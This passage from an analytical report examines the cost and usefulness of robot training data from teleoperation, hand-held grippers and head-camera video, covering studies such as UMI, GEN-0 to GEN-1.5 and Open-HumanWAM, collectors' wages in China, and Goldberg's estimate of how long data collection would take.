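The resulting policies were good at short tasks and poor at the longest one. Diffusion Policy, the most successful common method, lifted an object in every trial and tidied up in 94%, but completed the kitchen task in only 12%. The kitchen task had more than 17 hours of demonstrations, over twice as many as any other task, so its low score was not due to less recording time. In a separate check on a real arm, a policy trained on 98 expert demonstrations lifted the object in 52% of trials. COBALT shows that novices can produce useful recordings quickly, but the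 evidence that they can teach a robot long tasks is weak.

### Learning from the robot's own attempts

A commentary in the trade publication The Robot Report argues that a system which needs fresh demonstrations for anything new is essentially a labour system, and that hours logged do not measure progress. Results on box folding support part of this criticism. The pretrained policy from Allshire and colleagues could not fold a cardboard box at all. They had operators record ten more hours of demonstrations under stricter instructions, but training on these raised performance to only 24%. They judged that buying enough demonstrations for every such task would be too expensive.

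The policy had learned the order of the steps but could not make small corrections when a flap was out of place. So the team let it fold boxes and had a person take over when it struggled, a version of the DAgger method from the first section. Each round produced only 1 to 1.5 hours of data. People were in control for about 30% of the first round and 15% of the second. Allshire and colleagues considered these corrections crucial to good performance.

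Wages per robot-hour could also fall if operators step in only to correct the robots. If each robot needs help 15% of the time and can signal when it is stuck, one person could cover three robots and be busy for less than half the shift. At the high-wage site, sharing an operator and the supervision among three robots would reduce the cost of a robot-hour from $48 to $20. The saving would be smaller if the same person also had to reset the scenes.

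Physical Intelligence has made more use of data from robots acting on their own. Its earlier models, π0, π0.5 and π0.6, took as input a short description of the task and what the robot could see. The company then used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and learns from the results, to train versions of π0.6 for single jobs such as making espresso or folding laundry. Ai and colleagues trained π0.7 on recordings of these specialised models, human demonstrations, failed attempts and corrections.

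A model that copies failures indiscriminately will learn to fail, so the training data for π0.7 include labels for each episode's speed, its quality on a scale of one to five, and whether the robot made a mistake in a given segment. With these labels, the model learns how actions differ between good and bad attempts. When it controls a robot, engineers ask for quality five, no mistakes and a fast time.

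The resulting general model succeeded as often as the specialists at espresso, laundry and box building, and was faster at the hardest laundry and at boxes. When trained without recordings of the robots' own attempts, it did worse on all of these tasks, especially in successes per hour. Those attempts cost money too, but the recordings are close to by-product data because the company had already paid for most of the attempts to test and train earlier models.

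The labels also made weaker human recordings worth keeping. Ai and colleagues sorted laundry demonstrations by quality and speed and trained models on the best 30%, 50%, and 80%, and on all of them. Performance kept rising as they added weaker recordings with labels, but without labels, more data could make the model worse. If this applies to computer work, a developer who buys project records should pay someone to mark the mistakes in flawed records rather than throw those records away.

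Some new tasks needed no teleoperation. A person taught π0.7 to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer by giving it one verbal instruction at a time, such as "open the air fryer". The team then trained a second model to give the instructions, and the robot did about as well with that model as with the person. π0.7 could also transfer a skill to a different robot. It folded shirts with an 80% success rate on a large pair of industrial arms for which the company had no laundry recordings. The ten experienced operators, also folding shirts on those arms for the first time, succeeded 80.6% of the time. A company can therefore sometimes record demonstrations on a cheap, light robot and use the skill on an expensive one.

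AgiBot has adopted a similar mixture, but most of its recordings still involve people. AGIBOT (2026) announced a public release in September with 11,430 episodes of 14 tasks, including plugging in network cables and unlocking doors. Robots working alone produced 1,024 successes and 1,369 failures, together about a fifth of the episodes. In the rest, a person either demonstrated the task or took over partway through.

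## Hand-held and wearable grippers in place of robots

Teleoperation requires a robot for every hour of recording, and people work more slowly through a robot than with their own hands. Some researchers have therefore given demonstrators only the robot's gripper. A person holds it, squeezes a trigger to close its fingers, and does the task directly, while a camera on the gripper films what the robot's wrist camera would film. Software then calculates where the gripper moved and how far its fingers opened, which provides the action labels that ordinary video lacks.

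Early devices of this kind could do little more than pick things up and put them down. *Universal Manipulation Interface* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2024) described a version that also worked for fast and two-handed tasks. The UMI gripper has 3D-printed parts, weighs 780 grams and costs $73, plus $298 for a GoPro camera and accessories.

All the sensor data comes from the GoPro. Software calculates the gripper's path by tracking features of the room from frame to frame and combining them with readings from the camera's motion sensor. The average error is about 6 millimetres in position and 3.5 degrees in rotation. Markers on the fingers show how far apart the fingers are. A fisheye lens gives a wide view, and a mirror on each side helps the policy judge depth by showing objects from another angle.

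To use the recordings, engineers fit the same fingers and camera to a robot arm, so the policy receives almost the same images as in training. The policy outputs the gripper's next positions relative to its current one, and the arm's controller converts these into joint movements. One policy placed an espresso cup on its saucer in 20 of 20 trials, and in 18 of 20 on a different make of arm. When Chi and colleagues expressed the movements as positions in a fixed coordinate system instead, success fell to 5 of 20, probably because of calibration errors.

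In the recordings, images and movements are synchronized, but a robot's cameras and motors lag, so the software sends each command early to compensate. Without this correction, success at tossing objects into bins fell from 87.5% to 57.5%.

With the gripper, a person demonstrated the cup task more than three times as fast as by teleoperation and about half as fast as with bare hands, counting the time to reset the scene. In the tossing task, the teleoperator completed no demonstrations in 15 minutes. But the teleoperator used a space mouse, a desktop controller that a person pushes and twists, and better controls might have narrowed the gripper's lead.

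Portability may matter more than speed. DROID's collectors had to wheel a desk-mounted robot to each new scene. With UMI, three people recorded 1,400 cup demonstrations in 30 homes, offices, restaurants and outdoor places. This took 12 person-hours, or about 31 seconds of one person's time per demonstration. The resulting policy succeeded in 72% of trials at two new places, one of them a fountain with water running over its top. A policy trained only on lab data never moved towards the cup there. The lab data had only 305 demonstrations, but those were enough for a perfect score in the lab.

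### What the gripper leaves out

The person holding the gripper can feel whether a cup is slipping, but the recording contains no direct measurement of touch or force. The soft fingers bend when they squeeze something, so their width gives a rough indication of grip. *RUMI* (2026) presents a later gripper with haptic feedback and cites several others that record force or touch.

The tracking software fails on some tasks. It relies on visible detail, so it can lose track of the gripper's position in front of a blank wall. A large moving object, such as a door or drawer, can fill the camera's view and cause the software to register the gripper as stationary. A person can also reach places and move in ways that a particular robot arm can't, so engineers have to filter out demonstrations that their robot could not follow. And because the gripper has only two fingers, the demonstrator loses much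 of the dexterity of a human hand.

The recordings also contain none of the robot's own mistakes, so they can't include corrections like those Allshire and colleagues needed for box folding. Demonstrators can stage some problems. In Chi and colleagues' seven-step dish-washing task, the demonstrator sometimes added more ketchup to the plate and washed it again, and the policy learned to resume washing when someone dirtied a plate. The policy completed all seven steps in 14 of 20 trials. Correcting unexpected failures still requires a robot and someone to supervise it.

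### Which extra demonstrations helped

Cheap recordings let researchers test which kinds of demonstration are worth collecting. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 40,000 demonstrations collected with UMI grippers and over 15,000 trials on real robots. Most of the work concerned two tasks, pouring from a bottle into a mug and setting a computer mouse straight on its pad. Testers gave each stage of an attempt up to three points, and the researchers converted the total to a score between 0 and 1. They tested every policy in rooms or with objects absent from its training data.

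To measure the effect of more objects, Lin and colleagues recorded 32 sets of objects in one room, with 120 demonstrations of each, and trained policies on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 of them. Eight were enough for a score above 0.8 with unfamiliar objects, and 32 raised it above 0.9. They then did the same with one set of objects in 32 rooms, and finally with 32 rooms that each had their own objects. In all three experiments, the gap between the score and a perfect 1 shrank roughly as a power law:

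1 − score = b / N^a

N is the number of objects, rooms or pairs of the two, and a and b are fitted constants. The fitted values of a imply these reductions in the gap each time N doubles:

| What doubles | Pouring | Placing a mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Objects, all in one room | 39% | 38% |
| Rooms, all with the same objects | 44% | 28% |
| Rooms, each with its own objects | 33% | 38% |

More repetitions improved scores much less. With 8, 16 and 32 rooms, each with its own objects, scores levelled off at about 400, 800 and 1,600 demonstrations, or 50 per room. In the largest dataset, with 64 sets of objects spread over 16 rooms, scores levelled off at about 800 demonstrations, and the remaining 5,600 or so raised them almost no further.

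Extra objects in the same room helped only when there were few rooms. In a single room, going from one set of objects to four raised the pouring score from 0.14 to 0.36. Across 16 rooms, the same change made almost no difference (0.74 with one set and 0.73 with four). Lin and colleagues therefore recommend as many rooms as possible, one set of objects in each, and 50 demonstrations for a task this difficult.

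They tried this recipe on two new tasks, folding a towel and unplugging a charger, with 32 rooms for each. Four people recorded everything in one afternoon, and the policies succeeded in 87.5% and 90% of trials in eight new rooms. If the afternoon lasted five hours, each person made a recording about every 22 seconds, and the labour would cost $720 at the American wage of $36 an hour assumed for teleoperators.

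Near-perfect performance would require far more data. For the mouse task, the formula predicts that a score of 0.99 requires 1,191 rooms, or about 60,000 demonstrations at 50 per room. The prediction may be well off, because each curve is fitted to only six points.

The recipe also depends on earlier training. Lin and colleagues' pouring policy scored 0.90 when it started from a vision model pretrained on a large collection of images, but 0.03 when the same kind of vision model was trained from scratch. They did not test whether a policy could learn a task from demonstrations of other tasks, which developers of general-purpose robots, or of agents that work on many kinds of projects, would most want to know.

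### Generalist's three models

The people Chi and colleagues thank for discussions include Pete Florence and Andy Zeng, two of the founders of Generalist AI. This robotics company, founded in 2024, has recorded people with hand-held and wearable devices on a much larger scale. In November 2025, Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* announced a model trained on 270,000 hours of recordings, more than 13 times the most generous estimate of all public robot data. The recordings came from thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces, and the company was adding over 10,000 hours a week.

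Later figures bear out that rate. Generalist had more than half a million hours by April 2026, about 22 weeks later:

(500,000 − 270,000) / 22 ≈ 10,500 hours a week

This is a minimum, because half a million is itself a minimum. The company also wrote in November that collection was accelerating. These totals are consistent with some acceleration, but the company could have reached them without any.

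GEN-0 provided evidence that so much data was useful. Generalist pretrained models on different amounts of it, fine-tuned them on 16 sets of tasks, and measured how well they predicted a person's next action. The error followed a power law:

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

D is the number of recorded movements in pretraining, and D_c and α are constants that Generalist fitted for each set of tasks. The company used the formula to predict how well a model would handle clothes after pretraining on a billion recordings. Unlike the formula in the first section, this one has no term for error that would remain even with unlimited data. If the devices fail to record something that a task requires, such as touch, the formula will predict too little error at large values of D.

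A version of GEN-0 with one billion parameters soon stopped benefiting from more data, while versions with six and seven billion kept improving. In blind tests on real robots, more pretraining raised success rates after fine-tuning on only 5.6 hours of task data. The best models still needed all of the available task data, more than 550 hours.

Generalist also found that the quality and variety of demonstrations mattered more than their volume. It pretrained models on eight datasets from three outside suppliers and compared the models' errors on ten sets of long tasks. Some datasets covered specific tasks, while others let people do anything they liked. Two datasets from the same supplier, labelled "Skills" and "Objs", presumably differed in whether the collectors varied the skills or the objects. The model trained on "Skills" had errors 3% to 4% smaller than the one trained on "Objs". Combining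 two datasets from another supplier produced larger errors than using either alone, so adding another dataset does not always help.

The published comparison doesn't fully support the conclusion. It omits the size of each dataset, so readers can't tell how much extra volume would make up for less variety. It also relies on prediction measures, which Lin and colleagues also found to be a poor guide to performance on a real robot. On another measure, which penalises a policy for proposing actions unlike the person's, the combined dataset did better than either of its parts. Generalist thinks a model with this pattern may be a better starting point for reinforcement learning. If so, the best data to buy depends on how the developer will train the model afterwards.

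GEN-1 followed in April 2026. Its pretraining used no robot data at all, only recordings of people wearing low-cost devices. For each new task, Generalist then added about one hour of robot data, and the model had to learn the task and the robot's body at the same time. The company published success rates for three tasks:

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
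| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| **Average** | **19%** | **64%** | **99%** |

The first two columns are the best evidence for the value of the recordings, because both describe versions of GEN-0 that differ mainly in pretraining. The rise from 64% to 99% has several possible causes, since GEN-1 had more data but also more computing power, better training methods and practice through reinforcement learning. Practice probably also explains much of GEN-1's speed. GEN-1 folded a box in about 12 seconds, compared with 34 for GEN-0, and could work faster than the people in the demonstrations.

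An hour of robot data would cost only $52 to $264 if operators recorded it by teleoperation, at the rates estimated in the previous section. Ten extra hours of box-folding demonstrations were not enough for Allshire and colleagues, although their boxes and robots were different. Generalist could manage with one hour because it had already paid for half a million hours of data on other activities.

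In August 2026 Generalist reduced the task data further. *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes a model that can attempt a new task after a single demonstration, with no further training. A person performs the task once with a pair of hand-held grippers, which takes 3 to 12 seconds. An engineer inserts the recording into the model's memory, which holds the last 30 seconds of input, and the robot tries the task straight away. Across ten tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet, it succeeded 59% of the time on average.

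Average success rose to 83% after ten small updates to the model's parameters, using five minutes of recordings, or about 50 demonstrations, per task. The updates changed the parameters by less than 0.15%, which suggests that the model already had most of the skill. *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展*, from the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园, similarly argues that a few seconds of demonstration can show the model which task to do but can't teach it from scratch how to grasp and control an object. Ted Xiao, a researcher who worked on Google DeepMind's robot models, nevertheless considers GEN-1.5 the best result so far in teaching robots from one demonstration.

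Engineers can also put two demonstrations into GEN-1.5's memory together. Given one recording of someone unzipping a pencil pouch and another of someone taking money out of it, the model did both in order and produced the movements in between. This suggests that, for agents, recordings of separate steps might sometimes replace a recording of the whole job.

Tasks like the pencil pouch are still far from whole projects, however. Generalist chose the tasks for all these tests, and it acknowledges that not everything it has tried reaches 99%. The tasks are also short. GEN-1 folded boxes 200 times in a row, but each box is a new 12-second task, much like METR's thousand separate maths problems. Generalist calls the GEN-1.5 tasks simple and says that skills learned from a single demonstration break down more easily than fine-tuned ones.

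A 12-second demonstration takes up 40% of GEN-1.5's memory, so the model can hold only 30 seconds at a time. A working month is about 20,000 times longer, so nobody could show GEN-1.5 a long project and ask it to do another. Language-model agents have different limits because they can keep notes and reread files.

The amount of pretraining also matters for the comparison. Generalist's half a million hours of recordings cover millions of short activities. The same number of hours is about 3,000 working months, so it would produce only about 3,000 examples of month-long projects. A developer would get far fewer distinct examples for the same wages, which would matter if variety is as important for projects as Lin and colleagues found it to be for rooms.

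### What a gripper worker earns

Investors are funding Generalist's approach. *Generalist AI raises $400M at $2B valuation* (Dotson, 2026) reported the company's June round, and *Generalist AI融资超13亿，8VC领投* (智东西, 2026) put a further round in August at about $198 million. A worker's account from China gives some idea of how much of such a budget would go to wages.

钛媒体's *日薪120元，我给机器人当“老师”* ("For 120 yuan a day, I was a robot's teacher", October 2026) describes the work of a 22-year-old in Shanxi province, who wore a virtual-reality headset and a battery backpack and held a gripper in each hand to fold clothes, sweep floors and wash dishes. The company wanted variety, so workers had to fold T-shirts, skirts and jackets and move between the bedroom and the living room. Each clip had to last at least two minutes, and reviewers rejected any with poor lighting, unclear pictures or incorrect movements.

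An eight-hour day shift paid 120 yuan (about $18) and an evening shift paid 135 yuan. Workers had to produce at least three usable hours of data per shift, so day-shift wages before bonuses were at most 40 yuan (about $6) per usable hour. The required minimum was 37.5% of the day shift, compared with the 25% assumed for teleoperation.

Part of the low price comes from low pay. The Shanxi worker earned about $2.25 an hour, while the estimate for a low-wage teleoperation site assumed $6. A fairer comparison uses $6 for both, along with the same $1 for supervision and $12 for checking and labelling. Two UMI grippers with cameras cost $742, or about ten cents an hour over three years of single shifts. A usable hour would then cost

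($6 + $1 + $0.10) / 0.375 + $12 ≈ $31

compared with $52 for teleoperation. Doing without the robot saves about 40%, and almost everything that remains is pay. The saving per demonstration could be larger, since people also complete tasks faster with a gripper. At Shanxi wages for everyone involved, the estimate falls to about $12.

Market prices are a little higher. *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* (易, 2026) reports that data recorded without a robot, including video from head cameras, sells for 100 to 300 yuan an hour, or roughly $15 to $45. Workers' pay also varies widely. In a September survey of such jobs, 北京日报's *具身智能产业发展打开灵活就业新通道 数据采集员上岗给机器人当“老师”* (2026) found direct hires earning 200 to 300 yuan a day and an agency worker earning 15 yuan an hour, the same rate as in Shanxi.

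People at the Shanxi company worked six days a week, so each produced at least 18 usable hours a week. About 580 of them could match Generalist's 10,500 hours a week. At their wages, half a million hours would cost 20 million yuan, or about $3 million. Generalist collects data in many places and probably pays more, but even ten times this amount would be small compared with the roughly $600 million it raised in those two rounds.

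Retaining workers may be harder than covering their wages. The grippers handled thin fabric poorly, and workers who dropped a garment had to start the clip again. They held their arms up for much of the day and often repeated one kind of fold more than ten times. Many left within two weeks, and the Shanxi worker left after a month. Meanwhile, the company shortened its two-day training and expected newcomers to perform like experienced staff after one day.

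Technical mistakes can be more expensive than dropped garments. The head of a data-collection team in Jiangsu told 钛媒体 that one wrong setting had ruined several hundred hours of recordings from wearable devices. At the $12 estimate, losing 300 hours would cost about $3,600. Another worker, in Chongqing, used grippers that weighed more than half a kilogram each, gave up on them in less than three weeks, and now records housework with only a head-mounted camera.

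## Head-camera video of people at work

A camera worn on the head leaves both hands free, so a person can record a whole shift of ordinary work. 易 describes a seamstress in a Chinese garment factory who earns an extra 10 yuan (about $1.50) an hour for wearing one at her sewing machine, as nearly all her colleagues now do. She would have sewn the garments anyway, so the recordings are by-product data.

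Head-camera video, which roboticists call egocentric video, is harder to learn from than gripper recordings because it shows bare hands. Engineers have to estimate how the hands moved and then convert that motion into movements a robot could make.

### From video to estimated actions

In *Open-HumanWAM*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) reduced 104,289 hours of video from five sources to a training set of 50,000 hours. Most of it came from HumanNet, a collection of a million hours of web video, more than 800,000 of them first-person.

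Their software drops clips that show only a few fingers at the edge of the picture, or that are shot too close to show the surroundings. It cuts a recording wherever the estimated position of a hand or the camera jumps implausibly. It also checks for hand movement in windows of 32 frames, about one second each, and discards a clip if the hands move in fewer than 70% of the windows. About 45% of the HumanNet video made it into the training set. The usable share may be higher, because the team also selected clips to reach a round total.

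In *HumanScale*, Ma and colleagues list two more steps, removing duplicates and reviewing the video for privacy. Video from a home or factory can show a bystander's face, a letter or a computer screen, and someone has to find these before the recording is sold or published.

Some devices track the hands during recording. *EgoDex* (Hoque, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used Apple's Vision Pro headset, whose cameras track every finger joint, to record 829 hours of tabletop tasks. With ordinary video, software has to estimate the hand's 3D position from a flat image. It must also work out how the camera moved, because a turn of the head makes a still hand appear to move.

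The last step turns the hand into an imaginary gripper. For each hand, the *Open-HumanWAM* team kept three numbers for the wrist's position, four for its rotation and one for how far the gripper would be open. They calculated the last number, g, from the distance d between the tips of the thumb and index finger:

g = (d − d_closed) / (d_open − d_closed)

Here d_closed and d_open are reference distances for a closed and an open hand, and the software limits g to between 0 and 1. If the reference distances were 1 and 11 centimetres, fingertips 6 centimetres apart would count as a half-open gripper. The other three fingers are not used. The resulting 16 numbers for two hands replace the commands a teleoperator would have given.

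These estimates are rough, but they make the video much more useful. The team pretrained one model only to predict how 1,000 hours of video would continue. They pretrained a second model on the same video to predict also the hand motion in about half of it. After identical training on robot demonstrations, the first model succeeded in 13.0% of simulated trials with unfamiliar backgrounds and the second in 34.8%. Video of a computer screen might likewise be less useful without a log of clicks and keystrokes. Keeping that log during the work would take almost no effort, whereas reconstructing it later would take more and introduce errors.

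Processing can't recover information the camera didn't record, such as how hard a hand is gripping. Fingers around a glass look much the same whether the grip is loose or tight, and the object often hides the fingertips. The seamstress feels whether two layers of cloth are aligned and adjusts her pressure, but 易 points out that a camera can't fully capture what she feels or how hard she presses. O’Shei (2026), in *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*, adds that the video contains nothing about the forces in a robot's joints or the limits of its motors. For tasks that depend on touch, this missing information raises E, the error in the first section's scaling formula that more hours of the same video would not remove.

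### Human video against robot data

*HumanScale* tested whether estimated human actions can be as useful as real robot actions. Ma and colleagues pretrained one model on 5,000 hours of HumanNet video and an identical model on 5,000 hours of teleoperation from several kinds of robot. They then trained both on the same 1,500 demonstrations from AgiBot World, 100 for each of 15 tasks. They compared the models' predicted actions with the operators' actions in recordings of the same 15 tasks and 25 new ones, none of which either model had seen.

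| Pretraining | Error on the 15 trained tasks | Error on 25 new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.0103 | about 0.0268 |
| 5,000 hours of robot data | 0.0071 | 0.0254 |
| 5,000 hours of human video | 0.0067 | 0.0204 |

Training on human video gave a 20% lower error than training on robot data for new tasks, and a nearly equal error for the trained tasks. Increasing the robot data from 100 to 5,000 hours reduced the error only on the trained tasks, while the error on new ones stayed at about 0.025.

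People work faster than teleoperated robots, so an hour of human video contains more attempts than an hour of robot data. In the 100-hour versions of the two datasets, the human video had about 45,000 attempts and the robot data about 8,000. Robot data might have done as well as the human video with the same number of attempts. But the comparison by hours is the relevant one for a developer who pays by the hour.

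The abstract of *HumanScale* makes the result sound stronger. It reports real-robot success rates 52.5 and 90 percentage points higher with human video, but the comparison is with a model that had no pretraining. Pretraining on human video raised success from 40% to 92.5% with familiar objects and from 0% to 90% with unfamiliar ones. The real-robot trials did not include the model pretrained on robot data.

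The comparison between human and robot data therefore relies on prediction error, which Allshire and colleagues found to be a poor guide to success. *Open-HumanWAM* partly addresses this problem with closed-loop tests on 50 simulated two-armed tasks. At 5,000 hours, human video still led robot data, 52.3% to 45.6%.

The team also increased the human video from 5,000 to 50,000 hours. With the better of their two model designs, success in simulated rooms with random clutter, lighting and backgrounds rose from 32.2% to 42.9%. In rooms identical to those in the robot demonstrations, success was about 88% with or without human video, so the video mainly helped the policy work in unfamiliar surroundings.

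In these tests, each tenfold increase in hours added a similar number of percentage points. At the market price of $15 to $45 an hour for robot-free data, going from 5,000 to 50,000 hours would cost $0.7 million to $2 million. If the trend continued, another similar gain would take 450,000 more hours and cost $7 million to $20 million.

Task variety again made hours of video more useful. *Open-HumanWAM* drew two series of smaller sets from one 5,000-hour collection. The 100-hour set covered 62 tasks in one series and 2,288 in the other. Success rose more steeply with hours in the first series, where the number of tasks grew too. Since both series end with the same 5,000 hours, this implies that the narrow sets started from a lower level of success. A buyer who can afford only 100 hours should therefore spread them over as many tasks as possible.

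A small amount of human video can be enough to teach a robot a single task. *HumanEgo* (2026) reports that a policy trained on 30 minutes of human video served bread successfully 95% of the time, compared with 65% for the same policy trained on 30 minutes of teleoperation. The comparison covers only one task, but it doesn't depend on large-scale pretraining.

### The robot data that developers still need

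Human video has reduced the need for robot recordings but not eliminated it. *EgoScale* (2026) describes a model for a robot hand, pretrained on 20,854 hours of head-camera video. Its developers then trained it on matched demonstrations of 344 tabletop tasks. People performed each task about 30 times, with cameras and sensors arranged as on the robot, and operators performed it about five times by teleoperation. The model learned how human movements correspond to robot movements from about 50 hours of this human data and only 4 hours of robot data.

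The survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) reports that the model's task completion score rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of video to 0.71 with 20,000. EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026) points out that the matched demonstrations and further robot training contributed to the final results, so the results do not show what human video can achieve alone. The robot hand was also unusually human-like. Pretraining still helped with a three-fingered hand, but the survey leaves open whether the method would work as well for hands that look nothing like human ones.

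The chip company NVIDIA has since used far more video. It trained GR00T N1.7, a robot model released in April 2026, on more than 20,000 hours of it (NVIDIA, 2026). Docca (2026) announced the model's successor, GR00T 2, in *Practice Makes Precise*. According to NVIDIA's breakdown in 易's article on the launch, the training data included about 403,000 hours of head-camera video, 10,000 hours of hand-held gripper recordings and 23,500 hours of teleoperation. The amount of human video had grown about twentyfold in seven months.

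The teleoperation data was only 5% of the total, but it exceeds the highest estimate of all public robot data. The teleoperation data would cost $1.2 million to $6.2 million at the rates estimated for paid teleoperation, and the head-camera video would cost $6 million to $18 million at market prices.

When NVIDIA increased the human video from none to the full amount, average progress on 72 real-robot tasks rose from 50% to 70%. Progress gives credit for partly finished tasks, so it is not a success rate. On 50 tasks that the target robot had never performed, GR00T 2 succeeded 40% of the time without a demonstration and 95% after five demonstrations, which took less than three minutes to record. The model still needed some general movement data to adapt to the robot's body.

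Other results favour mixing human and robot data. *HubEgo-100K* (2026) summarises an experiment in which two hours of robot data and one hour of human data produced a better policy than three hours of robot data. It cites another in which too large a share of human data made the policy worse. In *Open-HumanWAM*, adding 45,900 hours of human data to 14,600 hours of robot data raised the success rate on 20 real-robot tasks from 20.0% to 30.5%, without training on those tasks.

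Human video can also replace some of the robot demonstrations needed for each new task. In simulated scenes with unfamiliar backgrounds, a model pretrained on 5,000 hours of video did better with five demonstrations per task than a model without that pretraining did with fifty. If a demonstration lasts 30 seconds, 45 fewer demonstrations save about 22 minutes of teleoperation per task, worth roughly $20 to $99. This kind of pretraining makes sense for a company that plans to teach its robots many tasks, because the video would cost at least $75,000 and, even at a saving of $99 per task, would pay for itself only after about 750 tasks.

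### Hundreds of thousands of part-time recorders

The Chinese online retailer JD.com has the largest plan. 罗 (2026), in *WAIC 2026丨京东的"高质量具身智能数据生意"*, reports that the company intends to collect 10 million hours of human video in two years with the help of up to 600,000 people. Rest of World, a technology news site, reports a planned split of 100,000 employees and 500,000 others. The people already recording include staff at an elderly-care centre and a kiwifruit farm in the city of Suqian.

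If all 600,000 people took part, each would contribute about 17 hours. At the Shanxi gripper company's minimum of 18 usable hours a week, about 5,300 full-time workers could produce the same total. JD.com probably wants so many people for the variety of their homes and jobs. Build AI, another collector, also recorded many people briefly, with about 100,000 hours from 14,228 factory workers, or about seven hours each. Short recordings from many people suit robots that need many short examples, but they would not suit agents that need month-long ones, since 17 hours is about a tenth of a working month.

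中金在线 (2026) reported in November that JD.com had recorded more than 100,000 real work tasks in over 100 settings, but this count can't be converted into hours, so the company's progress toward its target is hard to measure. To reach that target, JD.com must average about 96,000 hours a week, nine times Generalist's rate.

Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, launched an app called Index in August 2026 that pays people to film themselves cooking and tidying. By October, the app had users in 112 countries and they had uploaded 37.5 million clips, according to figures from the company's founder reported by 易. The clips would total about 100,000 hours if they average ten seconds, or 625,000 hours if they average a minute, including some that will fail quality checks.

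觅蜂, a data company that grew out of AgiBot, claimed more than a million hours by late August. Its app pays 20 yuan per usable hour, and daily bonuses can raise this to 45. 易 tried it for half an hour, mostly wiping tables. Reviewers accepted just over 20 minutes of the video, for which 易 earned less than 10 yuan. Renting the camera costs 19 to 39 yuan a day, so at the basic rate it takes one to two usable hours to cover the rental.

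Paying people to do tasks for the camera costs more than recording a job already under way. Gao Bo, a mother in Shandong province, told Rest of World that she films herself doing chores for six hours a day at 20 yuan an hour, twice the seamstress's supplement. Her flat is spotless because she keeps cleaning it for the camera. Factory recordings avoid this artificial repetition, but some owners hesitate to allow cameras because they fear recording will slow their workers down. Employers might have the same worry about software that records computer projects.

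Sometimes the customer pays for the work that a company records. A Beijing resident paid 149 yuan (about $22) for three hours of housework by a robot and a human housekeeper. The robot folded about three pieces of clothing in an hour, and the housekeeper did most of the chores. The robot's maker, X Square Robot, got recordings from a real home, though it presumably had to pay the housekeeper.

### The cost of preparing an hour of video

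Preparing video can cost several times as much as capturing it. According to EconoTimes, an unnamed industry expert told ChinaTalk, a publication about China, that an hour of video costs about 100 yuan ($15) to capture and 500 to 700 yuan ($75 to $105) to prepare for robot training. At those estimated rates, JD.com's 10 million hours would cost $150 million to capture and $750 million to $1.05 billion to prepare.

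These estimates are hard to reconcile with the market price of 100 to 300 yuan an hour, which would not cover the cost of preparation. The expert may have meant recordings made to one customer's specifications. ChinaTalk reported that buyers may specify the lighting, background and even particular movements, and that exclusive contracts may prevent the seller from selling the recordings to anyone else. At a total cost of 600 to 800 yuan an hour, such video loses most of its price advantage over teleoperated data, which sells for 500 to 1,000 yuan an hour.

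For general pretraining video, preparation should cost much less, because software can do most of the filtering and hand tracking. Ma and colleagues describe this in *HumanScale* as a computing cost that a developer pays once. JD.com's own figures from April, reported in Gasgoo's *Tech Giants Turn to “Crowdsourced Data Collection” to Train Robots*, were a 60% cut in processing costs and 95% usable data. By July, according to 罗, a JD.com executive claimed that processing cost less than a tenth of what it had at first. A tenth of the expert's rate would be $7.50 to $10.50 an hour, which would fit market prices much better.

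Spending less on preparation can make the data less useful if it lets bad recordings through. The same executive said JD.com had trained models on 10,000 hours of good data and on 10,000 hours of flawed data. With the flawed data, adding hours did not always improve accuracy and sometimes reduced it.

### Goldberg's 100,000 years

In August 2025, Goldberg estimated that collecting one year of robot data per year would take 100,000 years to match the data behind language models. A year of continuous recording is 8,760 hours, so his target is 876 million hours. The collections of 2025 and 2026 can be used to test this estimate.

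| Collection | Hours | Years of continuous recording |
|---|---|---|
| Largest teleoperation dataset in Goldberg's estimate | about 9,000 | 1 |
| Generalist, November 2025 | 270,000 | 31 |
| Human video for GR00T 2 | 403,000 | 46 |
| Generalist, April 2026 | 500,000 | 57 |
| 觅蜂, August 2026 | 1,000,000 | 114 |
| JD.com's two-year target | 10,000,000 | 1,140 |
| Goldberg's target | 876,000,000 | 100,000 |

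The collection rate stayed at one year of data per year for less than three months. Reaching Goldberg's target of 876 million hours would take about 1,600 years at Generalist's rate of 10,500 hours a week, and about 175 years at JD.com's planned rate. If collectors reached 10 million hours and then doubled their total every year, they would pass the target in another six and a half years. At $15 an hour, collecting all 876 million hours would cost about $13 billion, compared with $46 billion for teleoperation at the low-wage rate.

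Goldberg, however, was counting only video combined with a robot's motor commands, which recordings of people lack, so most of these hours don't qualify. By his definition, GR00T 2's teleoperation data amounts to 2.7 years. JD.com also plans to collect a million hours from robots, which would be 114 years. Goldberg's own company, Ambi Robotics, had collected 22 years of data by the time he wrote, but all of it came from package-sorting machines.

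Goldberg also considered human video and put YouTube's total at about 35,000 years, but he argued that software could not recover hand motion from it precisely enough for robots to learn reliably. *Open-HumanWAM* shows that this was too pessimistic, since imprecise estimates of hand motion, mostly from web video, improved robot policies. He was right, however, that robots would still need their own data.

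Even JD.com's full 10 million hours would be about 1% of his target, and many of those hours may be nearly alike. Li Zhongyu, a robotics researcher in Hong Kong who favours egocentric video, told 易 that playing one clip 100,000 times might produce 100,000 hours but would add little useful information. Alan Fern, a robotics professor at Oregon State University, told Rest of World that the idea of using teleoperation and egocentric video to reach general-purpose robots is "just very unproven".

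How much data a general robot model needs is also uncertain. 罗 cites a brokerage, Guojin Securities, which estimates at least about ten million hours, roughly a hundredth of Goldberg's figure. The brokerage also put the world's supply of high-quality physical data at about 500,000 hours in early 2026. Generalist alone had more than that by April, so either the supply was growing very quickly or the brokerage would not have counted much of Generalist's data as high quality.

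## Waymo's recordings of hired drivers

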